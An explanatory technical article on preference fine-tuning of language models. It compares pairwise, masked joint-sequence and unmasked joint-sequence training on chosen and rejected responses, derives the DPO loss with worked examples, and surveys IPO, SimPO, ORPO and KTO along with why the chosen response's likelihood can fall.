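# Pairwise and joint-sequence training on chosen and rejected responses in preference fine-tuning

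## What preference pairs are and three ways to train on them

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model, in which developers adjust the model using comparisons between possible answers. It comes after pretraining, where the model learns to continue text from a very large corpus, and usually after training on example answers. Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x and two responses, one of which a person or a program has marked as better. Researchers call the better one the chosen response (here y+) and the worse one the rejected response (y−). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines a preference dataset as a collection of such triplets.

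A developer with a preference pair can run the two responses through the model separately or together in one text. In some cases this choice affects only how much computation training takes, and in others it changes what the model learns. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how a model scores a response.

### The likelihood of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole response is the product of these:

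p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula and treats the model as a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt and the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. "Policy" therefore means the model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

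Multiplying hundreds of numbers below one gives a result too small for a computer to store accurately, so programs add their logarithms instead. The sum is the log-likelihood of the response. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the response.

In an invented preference pair, the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?", the chosen response is "It is Canberra." and the rejected response is "It is Sydney." Each word and the full stop is one token, and a special end token closes the response. If the model gives "It" a probability of 0.5, "is" 0.9, "Canberra" 0.4, the full stop 0.9 and the end token 0.95, the chosen response has a probability of 0.154, the product of these numbers, and a log-likelihood of −1.87. If the rejected response has the same numbers except that "Sydney" gets 0.5, its probability is 0.192 and its log-likelihood is −1.65. The log-likelihoods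 differ by 0.22 only because of the city name, and the model is slightly more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one.

The developer can get these numbers without generating any text, because one pass of the finished response through the model gives the probability of every token in it. *Q-Reflector* (2026), a paper on models that review actions in graphical interfaces, describes a standard convention in which the sum covers every response token, including the first one and the end token, but excludes the prompt and the padding (filler that brings the sequences in a batch to equal length).

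One-pass scoring works because of causal attention. Attention lets the computation at one position in a text use information from other positions, and causal attention limits it to that position and earlier ones. The model therefore computes its probability for "Canberra" from only the question and "It is", even though the input already contains the full answer. Causal attention also means that a later passage in a sequence can depend on an earlier one, but not the reverse, and that the model's internal representation of a prompt is the same whatever response follows it.

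### Supervised fine-tuning, and why anyone keeps the rejected response

The simplest way to use a good answer is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the model's parameters to raise the log-likelihood of a given response, token by token. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that SFT uses the same loss function as pretraining. The main difference is that developers mask the prompt tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to produce responses rather than predict users' questions. With the invented pair, SFT would train the model on "It is Canberra." and ignore the other response.

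SFT on only the chosen response can also make the rejected response more likely. Suppose that it raises the probability of "It" from 0.5 to 0.9, "is" from 0.9 to 0.98 and "Canberra" from 0.4 to 0.5, while "Sydney" falls from 0.5 to 0.45. The probability of the right answer, "It is Canberra.", rises from 0.154 to 0.377. Although "Sydney" is less likely at the one position where the answers differ, "It is Sydney." becomes about 1.8 times as probable as before, rising from 0.192 to 0.339, because it shares the opening that the training made more likely.

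Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, recorded the same pattern in a real training run. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, on only the chosen responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons between dialogues. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses rose together, and those of the rejected responses were sometimes higher. They attribute this to the SFT loss having no penalty for the unwanted response. That seems right for whole responses but is a little too strong for single tokens, since probabilities at one position sum to one and raising the probability of "Canberra" must lower that of at least one other token. The model was tiny even for 2024, so the run is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it would be in a current system.

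A loss that includes y− can act directly on the difference between the two responses. Wang and Hegde (2024), in *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, describe the advantage as learning from contrasts, whereas SFT only mimics the chosen samples. However, Zhao and colleagues argue that training on a fixed set of preference pairs mostly shifts probability among responses the model could already produce, and only sometimes introduces new ones. The Australian example suits this kind of training because the model can already answer with either city and only needs to shift probability from one to the other.

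### Where the pairs come from

The classic source of preference pairs is a human annotator who picks between two responses. People find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. *Preference Data*, Lambert's chapter in the same textbook, gives this as a core reason this kind of data works so well. Annotators often mark their preference on a scale, such as five points from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle. Developers commonly reduce the mark to a binary label before training, so a strong preference and a faint one can end up with the same label.

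Human comparison is expensive. Lambert puts a serious effort at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and many teams use models instead. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* says that in most of the popular datasets, a frontier model rates the outputs of other models. UltraFeedback, an early dataset of this type, led to a common recipe: score several responses to a prompt, take the highest-scoring one as chosen, and draw the rejected one at random from those that scored lower. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, took their chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and their rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model roughly fifty times smaller. This difference in size largely replaces a judge in deciding which response to prefer.

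When a task has a checkable answer, a program can sort responses into chosen and rejected. *Q-Reflector* samples five responses per input from the model and compares each final verdict with a verified label. Responses with the right verdict become candidates for y+, and those with the wrong verdict become candidates for y−. This gave 559 usable pairs from 880 training inputs, partly because an input can't produce a pair if the model's responses are all right or all wrong. The check covers only the verdict, so a chosen response may still contain a bad explanation.

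Experts can also write the better answer themselves. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset in which experts wrote the accepted answer in 4,899 of 5,386 pairs (91%). The two answers in such a pair differ in authorship as well as quality, and a model trained on them could learn either difference.

As Lambert stresses, "chosen" means better than the alternative, not necessarily correct. Both responses in a pair may be right, or both wrong. This matters little for a method that only compares the two, but putting the word "bad" in front of the rejected response is harder to justify, because that response may be a correct answer that was slightly less clear.

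### One pair in three layouts

The table shows the pair about Australia's capital in each layout. "Available" means the model can attend to those tokens when computing the probability of the next one.

| Layout | What goes into the model | Available while scoring y+ | Available while scoring y− | What training changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate sequences | x then y+; separately, x then y− | x and the earlier tokens of y+ | x and the earlier tokens of y− | The difference between the log-likelihood of y+ given x and that of y− given x |
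| Masked joint sequence | x, y+, y− in one text, with attention between the responses blocked | x and the earlier tokens of y+ | x and the earlier tokens of y− | The same difference |
| Unmasked joint sequence | x, y−, y+ in one text, with ordinary causal attention | x, all of y−, and the earlier tokens of y+ | x and the earlier tokens of y− | The log-likelihood of y+ given both x and y−, often along with that of y− given x |

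**Pairwise likelihood comparison** runs the chosen and rejected responses through the model as two separate sequences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a program that joins the prompt to each response, pads the two sequences to equal length, runs both through the model and adds up the log-probabilities of each response's tokens. In its example, one sequence reads "What is the capital of Australia? It is Canberra." and the other "What is the capital of Australia? It is Sydney." The model processes each sequence independently, and only the loss compares their sums, −1.87 for Canberra and −1.65 for Sydney. Training raises the Canberra sum relative to the Sydney sum. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the standard form of this method, first measures each sum against the one from a frozen copy of the model from before preference training.

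**Masked joint sequence.** Both separate sequences begin with the same prompt, so the computer processes it twice. Wang and Hegde point out that the second pass is wasted, because under causal attention the prompt's internal representation cannot depend on the response. The waste is trivial for a six-word question but not for a request to summarize a long article. To avoid it, the program writes the prompt once, puts both responses after it, and adds a mask that stops the tokens of "It is Sydney." from attending to those of "It is Canberra." It also numbers the positions of the second response as if it followed the prompt directly. The model then returns −1.87 and −1.65 again, apart from rounding, and the loss and the parameter update are the same as with separate sequences. *Preference Packing* (Cho, 2026) extends this equivalent method to more than two responses. So the fact that two responses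 share a sequence does not show whether the model learns from one while producing the other.

**Unmasked joint sequence.** This method removes the mask, puts the rejected response first and labels both responses: "What is the capital of Australia? Bad: It is Sydney. Good: It is Canberra." Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) trained models on texts of this form in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*. When the model reaches the last word, its context already includes "Sydney" with a label that rules it out. Even without training, the probability of "Canberra" might be 0.8 instead of the earlier 0.4, because this is a different and easier prediction.

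The quantity that training raises is different too. Leaving the labels aside, the log-likelihood of the combined text splits into two parts:

log p(y−, y+ | x) = log p(y− | x) + log p(y+ | x, y−)

If the loss covers the whole text, training raises both parts, including the probability of giving the wrong answer to the bare question. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of loss for mathematics, on texts that contain one or more wrong solutions, each followed by a fixed reflection prompt, and then a correct solution. A developer can also restrict the loss to the final response, which leaves only the second part. Neither version has a term that pushes down the probability of the rejected response. Pairwise comparison trains the policy to move away from y−, whereas here y− serves as context and, when the loss covers the whole text, also as a target.

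The order of the responses also matters, because under causal attention tokens can't attend to later ones. If y+ comes first, the joint log-probability splits into log p(y+ | x) + log p(y− | x, y+). The first term is ordinary SFT on the chosen response. The second, the only term in which the model sees both responses, trains it to follow a good answer with a worse one.

### Two learning problems

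The layouts differ in whether deleting y− from the input, with the model's parameters fixed, changes the probability of y+. With separate sequences or a masked joint sequence, the probability stays the same, and the model is learning about p(y+ | x), the probability of the good response given only the prompt. With an unmasked joint sequence that puts y− before y+, the probability changes, and the model is learning p(y+ | x, y−), the probability of the good response given the prompt and a bad attempt.

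People normally supply only the question x, so p(y+ | x) is what matters for a first answer, and raising p(y+ | x, y−) need not raise it. In the Australian example, a model could do well in training by learning to name a different city from the one labelled bad, yet still answer "Sydney" when it sees the question alone. It could also learn something general about what makes answers good, which would carry over because the same parameters produce both probabilities. Which of these happens can't be derived from the algebra and has to be tested by experiment. Chain of Hindsight has this gap between training and use, since its prompt at the time of use carries the label "Good", but its training texts could have a bad answer before that label. If the application does supply a draft to improve, p(y+ | x, y−) is the right probability to train.

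## Training by comparing two separate likelihoods

A developer who wants better first answers has to change p(y+ | x) and p(y− | x). The crudest way is to raise the log-likelihood of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one, without limiting either change. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, tried this as a baseline on summaries of Reddit posts, and the trained model wrote the word "when" over and over. They attribute this to the unlimited lowering. A log-likelihood has no lower bound, so training can keep reducing the loss by making the rejected response less likely, even if this damages the rest of the model's output. Their alternative, DPO, measures both log-likelihoods relative to those of a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, and makes smaller updates on pairs where the chosen response is already ahead by a large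 margin on this measure.

### From a reward to a loss

DPO starts from the problem that developers solve in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF they first train a reward model, a network that gives each response a score r(x, y), and then train the policy by reinforcement learning to produce responses with high scores. Training on the score alone would push the policy toward text on which the reward model is unreliable. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, whose probabilities are written here as p_ref:

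maximize over p: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The average is over responses sampled from the policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] over the same responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and β is the penalty per unit of divergence.

This problem has an exact solution. Consider the distribution

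p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of p_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response and makes the probabilities add up to one. Some algebra turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β × KL(p ‖ p*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is at best zero, which happens only when p equals p*. So p* is the optimal policy.

The optimal policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, and a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model. In the example about Australia's capital, the reference model gives "It is Canberra." 0.8 times the probability of "It is Sydney." If the right answer's reward is higher by 1, the optimal policy makes it about 2.2 times as likely as the wrong one at β = 1, and about 17,600 times as likely at β = 0.1.

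Nobody can compute p* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over all possible texts. But the formula also works in the other direction, and gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

r(x, y) = β log [p*(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

What remains is to connect rewards with preference data. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, makes the probability that one response beats another depend only on the difference between their rewards:

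P(y+ beats y− | x) = σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. The sum over all possible texts is gone. Rafailov and colleagues then put the policy they are training in the place of p* and choose its parameters to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means minimizing

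L = −log σ(β × [log (p(y+ | x) / p_ref(y+ | x)) − log (p(y− | x) / p_ref(y− | x))])

The expression in square brackets is the margin m, which is the chosen response's log-likelihood gain over the reference model minus the rejected response's gain. The loss is then −log σ(βm). Each term in the margin is the log of a ratio, so a program computes it by subtracting one log-likelihood from another.

Dropping Z(x) loses nothing, because adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every reward changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that their log-ratio can represent any reward function up to such a shift. This is what the paper's subtitle means by calling the language model "secretly a reward model". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, points out that DPO still depends on the quality and coverage of a fixed dataset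 and can inherit its biases.

### A worked example and the gradient

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-likelihood of −52 and the rejected one −55. After training with β = 0.1, the policy gives them −50 and −60. The chosen response has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 5, so the margin is 2 − (−5) = 7. Multiplying by β gives 0.7. The policy now implies a probability of σ(0.7) = 0.668 for the annotator's choice, and the loss is −log 0.668 = 0.403.

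The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters is

∇L = −β × σ(−βm) × [∇ log p(y+ | x) − ∇ log p(y− | x)]

Each training step moves against the gradient, which raises the log-likelihood of y+ and lowers that of y−. The factor σ(−βm) weights this pair's contribution to the gradient. It equals the probability that the policy's implied rewards still assign to the wrong order, which is 1 − 0.668 = 0.332 in the example. The table shows how the loss and the weight change with the margin at β = 0.1.

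| Margin | Implied probability of the annotator's choice | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 0.332 | 1.103 | 0.668 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 0.668 | 0.403 | 0.332 |
| 30 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

A pair that the policy has moved in the wrong direction pushes about twice as hard as the example pair, and a pair with a margin of 30 hardly pushes at all. (An appendix to the DPO paper swaps the two responses and so arrives at a weight that grows as the policy improves. The main text has the correct form.)

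The reference model's likelihoods are constants, so they contribute nothing to the two ∇ terms and affect training only through the weight. Removing the weight therefore also removes the reference model, leaving the crude method that produced the endless repetition of "when". That failure is evidence for using the weight and the reference model together, but it can't show what each contributes separately.

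The loss also depends only on the margin. If the chosen response's log-likelihood had fallen by 3 and the rejected one's by 10, the margin would again be 7 and the loss 0.403. The chosen response's likelihood can therefore fall while the margin grows, which is called likelihood displacement, without being penalized.

The 2023 experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. On the Reddit summaries, GPT-4 rated the DPO model's summary above the human-written one about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. When human raters compared summaries from the two methods, they chose DPO's in 58% of cases. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether the method would work on much larger models. According to Lambert, it caught on after a short delay while people worked out that it needs surprisingly low learning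 rates, and the developers of Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron 4 went on to use DPO or a variant of it.

### Running the training

The developer starts from a model that has been through SFT and keeps a frozen copy as the reference model, so every margin begins at zero. If the pairs came from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the chosen responses to bring the reference model closer to the text in the dataset. The SFT stage can be small. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) ran SFT on different shares of UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 conversations. With 5–10% of the set, most of the methods they tested reached at least 95% of their full-set score.

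The reference model never changes, so the program can compute that model's log-likelihoods for the whole dataset once and store them. Lambert says this halves peak memory compared with running both models side by side. For each batch, the program then computes the policy's log-likelihoods for both responses in each pair, subtracts the stored values and computes the loss.

Thinking Machines Lab's *DPO and Preference Learning*, a tutorial for the company's fine-tuning library, follows the usual practice of putting loss weights only on the response tokens. Including the prompt tokens would not change the DPO loss, because the same prompt log-likelihood appears in both sums and cancels. It would distort methods that average over tokens or score each response alone, so leaving the prompt tokens out is safer.

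The best value of β can be far below the common default. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 for most tasks and 0.5 for summarization, and Thinking Machines Lab recommends 0.05 to 0.5, starting at 0.1. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched for the best value and found 0.1 for mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model but 0.003 for general instructions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The lowest value in the recommended range is more than fifteen times 0.003, so a search limited to that range would have missed the best setting for the Llama model. At β = 0.003, a margin of 7 leaves the weight at 0.495, and the margin must reach about 1,000 before the weight falls below 0.05.

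Learning rates are lower than in SFT. Rafailov and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ with batches of 64, and Gorbatovski and colleagues searched between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ after an SFT stage at 6 × 10⁻⁶. Thinking Machines Lab's default of 10⁻⁵ is higher, probably because its example uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights and usually works with higher learning rates. The tutorial recommends one to three passes over the data and warns that DPO overfits easily.

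The first number to check during training is the loss at the first step. It should be log 2, or 0.693, because the policy and the reference model are still identical, and a different value points to a bug. The tutorial's code also reports an "accuracy", which is the share of pairs with a positive margin, and a "margin" already multiplied by β, so the worked pair's margin would appear as 0.7, not 7.

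High accuracy can overstate how often the model finds the chosen response more likely than the rejected one. In the Australian example, the chosen response starts 0.22 behind, so a margin of 0.1 would count as correct even though "Sydney" was still the more likely answer. It also helps to log the two responses' gains separately, as the original DPO code allows, because you can't tell from the margin alone whether the chosen response is becoming more or less likely.

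### What other methods change

DPO's loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so there is always some pressure to widen the margin. Conflicting labels on the same pair would narrow the margin, but most datasets have only one label per pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that wins every recorded comparison has an infinitely higher reward, so no positive β can keep the policy near the reference model.

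Azar and colleagues designed identity preference optimization (IPO) for this problem. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes it, IPO replaces the reward with the probability that a response beats one drawn from a fixed policy. That probability can't exceed 1, so the optimal policy stays within a bounded distance of the reference model even when every label agrees. The loss becomes a squared distance from a target margin:

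L_IPO = (m − 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1 the target margin is 5. The pair from the worked example has a margin of 7, so its loss is 4 and the next step narrows the margin, whereas DPO would widen it further. A survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), cites a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

IPO's target applies to the ratio of the two likelihoods. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that this does not keep either likelihood close to its starting value. The target is also relative to the reference model, and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model can therefore reach zero IPO loss and still rank the pair wrongly. For example, if the reference model puts the rejected response 8 ahead in log-likelihood,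 meeting a target margin of 5 still leaves the rejected response 3 ahead.

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) removes the reference model altogether. *SimPO* (2024), by Meng, Xia and Chen, scores a response by its average log-probability per token and requires the chosen response to lead by a set amount γ. *RainbowPO* (2024) writes the loss as

L_SimPO = −log σ((β/|y+|) log p(y+ | x) − (β/|y−|) log p(y− | x) − γ)

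where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. Suppose that in the worked example the chosen response has 40 tokens and the rejected one 60. Their averages are −50/40 = −1.25 and −60/60 = −1.00, so by SimPO's measure the rejected response is ahead. With β = 2 and γ = 1 the loss is 1.70 and the weight 0.82, against 0.40 and 0.33 under DPO. The two methods would treat the same pair very differently.

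One reason for the change is practical, since training without a reference model takes less memory and computation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) adds that generation depends on the average log-likelihood, not on DPO's ratio to a reference model. This is true of methods that rank candidate texts by their average log-likelihood, but ordinary sampling follows the total probability, which favours the chosen response in the example.

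The evidence for averaging itself is better. When Meng, Xia and Chen removed the division by length from SimPO's loss, the model's likelihoods rose strongly with response length, and it did badly on pairs where the better response was shorter. DPO, however, subtracts the reference model's log-likelihood, which also falls with length, so it already removes much of the effect of length.

Odds-ratio preference optimization (ORPO), the method of Hong, Lee and Thorne, also does without a reference model, and it merges SFT and preference training into one stage. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) gives the loss as

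L_ORPO = −log p(y+ | x) − λ log σ(log [odds(y+ | x) / odds(y− | x)]), with odds = p/(1 − p)

The first term is ordinary SFT on the chosen response, and λ sets the strength of the comparison. ORPO computes p from the average log-probability per token. Using the total instead would make the odds pointless, because a whole response with a log-likelihood of −50 has a probability so close to zero that p and p/(1 − p) are practically equal. With the averages above, p is 0.287 for the chosen response and 0.368 for the rejected one, so the log odds ratio is −0.37, compared with −0.25 for the plain log ratio. The odds enlarge differences more as probabilities approach 1.

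Training in a single stage is convenient but seems to lower quality. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with ORPO's full loss and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge model prefers the model's answers to those of a fixed opponent, corrected for length. Its win rate was 14.8%. When they did SFT first and then trained on the comparison term alone, the win rate was 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%.

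Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), from Ethayarajh and colleagues, trains on single responses rather than pairs, each labeled desirable or undesirable, for example by a user's thumbs up or down. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) traces the method to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. KTO compares a response's log-likelihood gain over the reference model with a baseline that estimates how far the policy as a whole has moved. The loss falls as the gain rises above the baseline for a desirable response or drops below it for an undesirable one, and it levels off at both ends.

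*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that, besides β, KTO has separate weights for desirable and undesirable examples. A developer can use these weights to correct an imbalance between the two. A developer can also use KTO on preference pairs by splitting them into single labelled responses, but this discards the information that both responses answered the same prompt, and it wrongly labels some rejected responses "undesirable".

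### Pairwise against pointwise objectives

For several years it was hard to tell whether giving up the comparison makes results worse, because each new method came with its own training recipe. In a study first released in 2025, Gorbatovski and colleagues tested eight methods with the same recipe. The losses of DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, meaning that they depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four are pointwise. Like KTO, which the study did not include, they have separate terms that push the chosen score up and the rejected score down. Aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), for instance, uses the same odds as ORPO but minimizes −log p(y+ | x) − log(1 − p(y− | x)). The other pointwise methods are APO-Zero, noise contrastive alignment (NCA) and Cal-DPO.

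Every method started from an SFT model and used the same fixed pairs. The researchers removed the built-in SFT term from ORPO and ASFT and added a β like DPO's. For nearly every combination of method and model, they tried at least six values of β with several learning rates and kept the best result. This search took about 651 GPU-days in total.

The table gives the best scores in percent. The Llama models trained on about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The Qwen 2.5 models trained on about 53,000 pairs of worked solutions, and the mathematics score is their average over six benchmarks with checkable answers.

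| Method | Loss | Llama 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen 7B, mathematics | Qwen 14B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 5.0 | 10.3 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
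| NCA | pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one, by 5.1 points on average. The same was true on Mistral 7B and on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the gap was 1.5 points. The two groups overlapped on the smaller Qwen model and were nearly level on the smaller Llama. On Reddit summaries, an easy task, almost all methods won over 90% of comparisons, and the pointwise method APO-Zero did best.

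The p-value for the 8B result is 0.014, the lowest this test can give, because there are only 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four. The two groups also aren't cleanly separated, because Cal-DPO's loss contains a DPO-like comparison as well as two pointwise terms. The best evidence comes from pairs of losses that use the same score and differ only in whether they compare the chosen and rejected responses. In one such pair, ORPO beats ASFT by 2.0 points on the 14B Qwen model. The researchers built two more pairs from other published scores, and the pairwise version won by 2.4 and 0.9 points. Using an odds as the score instead of a ratio to a reference model made no consistent difference.

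Their explanation involves shifts that change the scores of both responses to a prompt by the same amount. Adding 3 to both gains in the worked example would change them from 2 and −5 to 5 and −2, but the margin would still be 7 and DPO's loss would not change. A pointwise loss generally would change, so pointwise training also adjusts the overall level of the scores for each prompt, which takes up some of the model's limited capacity. A model can learn both the margin and the level on an easy task, and neither kind of loss works well on a very hard one, so the gap should appear on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

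Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this with tiny networks on artificial data, using 1,000 runs per setting. All the losses did equally well unless the data had a built-in difference in level between prompts. In that case, the pairwise losses did better at intermediate network sizes, but the advantage disappeared once the networks were large enough. This result fits the explanation, but the explanation is harder to test on real models because it is consistent with either a gap or no gap between the losses, and nobody has an independent measure of which tasks count as intermediate. The study covers only fixed datasets and models of up to 14 billion parameters, so it does not show what happens when the policy generates new pairs during training.

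*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), a later comparison that includes KTO, found that the ranking of methods reversed with model size. At 3 billion parameters, plain SFT scored 18.4%, KTO 15.3%, DPO 14.4% and SimPO 6.9%, below the untrained baseline. At 7 billion, SimPO led with 85.8%, followed by DPO (83.9%), IPO (81.4%), KTO (80.2%) and SFT (76.4%). KTO scored below all three pairwise methods at 7 billion, which fits the pattern Gorbatovski and colleagues found. Its lead over DPO at 3 billion is well within the variation between DPO runs.

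The reversal may have less to do with size than the study suggests. Its reported gains and losses imply that the 3B model scored about 11% before training and the 7B model about 76%. A model that usually fails may need good examples to imitate, while one that usually succeeds may gain more from learning which of its answers to avoid. The collapse of SimPO, which has no reference model, on the weaker model also suggests that a reference model helps keep training stable. Gorbatovski and colleagues likewise found that methods with a reference model were less prone to lose quality at poor settings, although these methods' best results were no better.

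Lambert considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data. The Llama results mostly support this. With the same pairs, moving from the 3B to the 8B model added about 15 points to DPO's score, and even the weakest preference method doubled the 8B model's SFT score, while the four pairwise methods scored within 1.5 points of each other.

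## Why the chosen response can become less likely, and the remedies

DPO's loss depends only on the margin, so it is the same whether the chosen response's log-likelihood rises by 2 and the rejected one's falls by 5, or the chosen one's falls by 3 and the rejected one's falls by 10. A developer who wants the model to write the chosen response would much prefer the first outcome.

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so any probability the two responses lose must go to others. "It is Canberra." and "It is Sydney." start with a combined probability of 0.346. If their log-likelihoods fell by 3 and 10, the right answer would drop from 0.154 to 0.008 and the wrong one almost to zero, while all other responses together would rise from 0.654 to 0.992. The loss has no term for any of these other responses, which include both correct answers ("Canberra is the capital.")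 and incorrect ones ("It is Melbourne.").

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that the logarithm gives the rejected response far more influence on the loss. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising the chosen response's probability to 1 adds only 0.92 to the margin. Lowering the rejected one's to 0.01 adds 2.30, and lowering it further can increase the margin without limit. When they trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes, both log-likelihoods fell under DPO, and so did the combined probability of the pair. Ordinary training uses far more data and far fewer passes, so this run demonstrates the tendency but is weak evidence of its usual size.

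### Overlapping gradients

The shape of the loss allows the chosen response to become less likely. This can happen even though each training step includes an upward push on that response, because the same parameters produce both responses.

Let g+ be the gradient of log p(y+ | x), the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and g− the same for the rejected response. A DPO step moves the parameters by C × (g+ − g−), where C combines the step size, β and the pair's weight. To a first approximation, each log-likelihood changes by the dot product of its own gradient with that movement:

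change in log p(y+ | x) ≈ C × (|g+|² − g+·g−)

change in log p(y− | x) ≈ C × (g+·g− − |g−|²)

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derived these formulas and called the coupling "gradient entanglement". The dot product g+·g− measures how much the two gradients overlap. If it is larger than |g+|², the push against the rejected response lowers the chosen response's log-likelihood by more than the direct push raises it. With |g+|² = 4, g+·g− = 5 and |g−|² = 9, the chosen log-likelihood changes by −1 and the rejected one by −4, in units of C, so the margin grows by 3. The margin can never shrink in such a step, because its change is C × |g+ − g−|², which cannot be negative.

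The table compares this case with two others.

| Case | Squared length of g+ | Squared length of g− | Overlap | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small overlap | 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 | +9 |
| Large overlap, rejected gradient longer | 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| Large overlap, chosen gradient longer | 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

In the last row both responses become more likely, which is a problem if training is meant to stop the model from producing responses like y−. On Reddit summaries, Yuan and colleagues recorded one run in which both log-likelihoods rose and another in which both fell. They often found that the rejected gradient had the larger norm, which makes it more common for both to fall.

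They did not fully explain this difference in length, but a calculation by Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, suggests one cause. The model turns each token's raw score, or logit, into a probability. For a token with probability p, the absolute values of the entries in the gradient of log p with respect to the logits sum to 2(1 − p), so tokens the model already predicts confidently contribute little. SFT, which usually precedes DPO, may have made the chosen tokens more predictable, and DPO then makes the rejected tokens less predictable. Both changes would tend to lengthen g− relative to g+.

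Yuan and colleagues show in simplified settings that the overlap grows with the number of tokens the two responses share. They also show that the overlap of two whole responses can be large and positive even when the overlap at individual tokens is small or negative. Methods that treat some tokens differently from others might therefore help.

### The squeezing effect

The formulas above show whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely, but not which other response gains probability. In their work on the learning dynamics of fine-tuning, Ren and Sutherland (2024) found that lowering a response's probability shifts it mainly to whatever was already most likely under the model. They called this the squeezing effect. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes it as reducing the probability of every response except the one with the highest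 model confidence.

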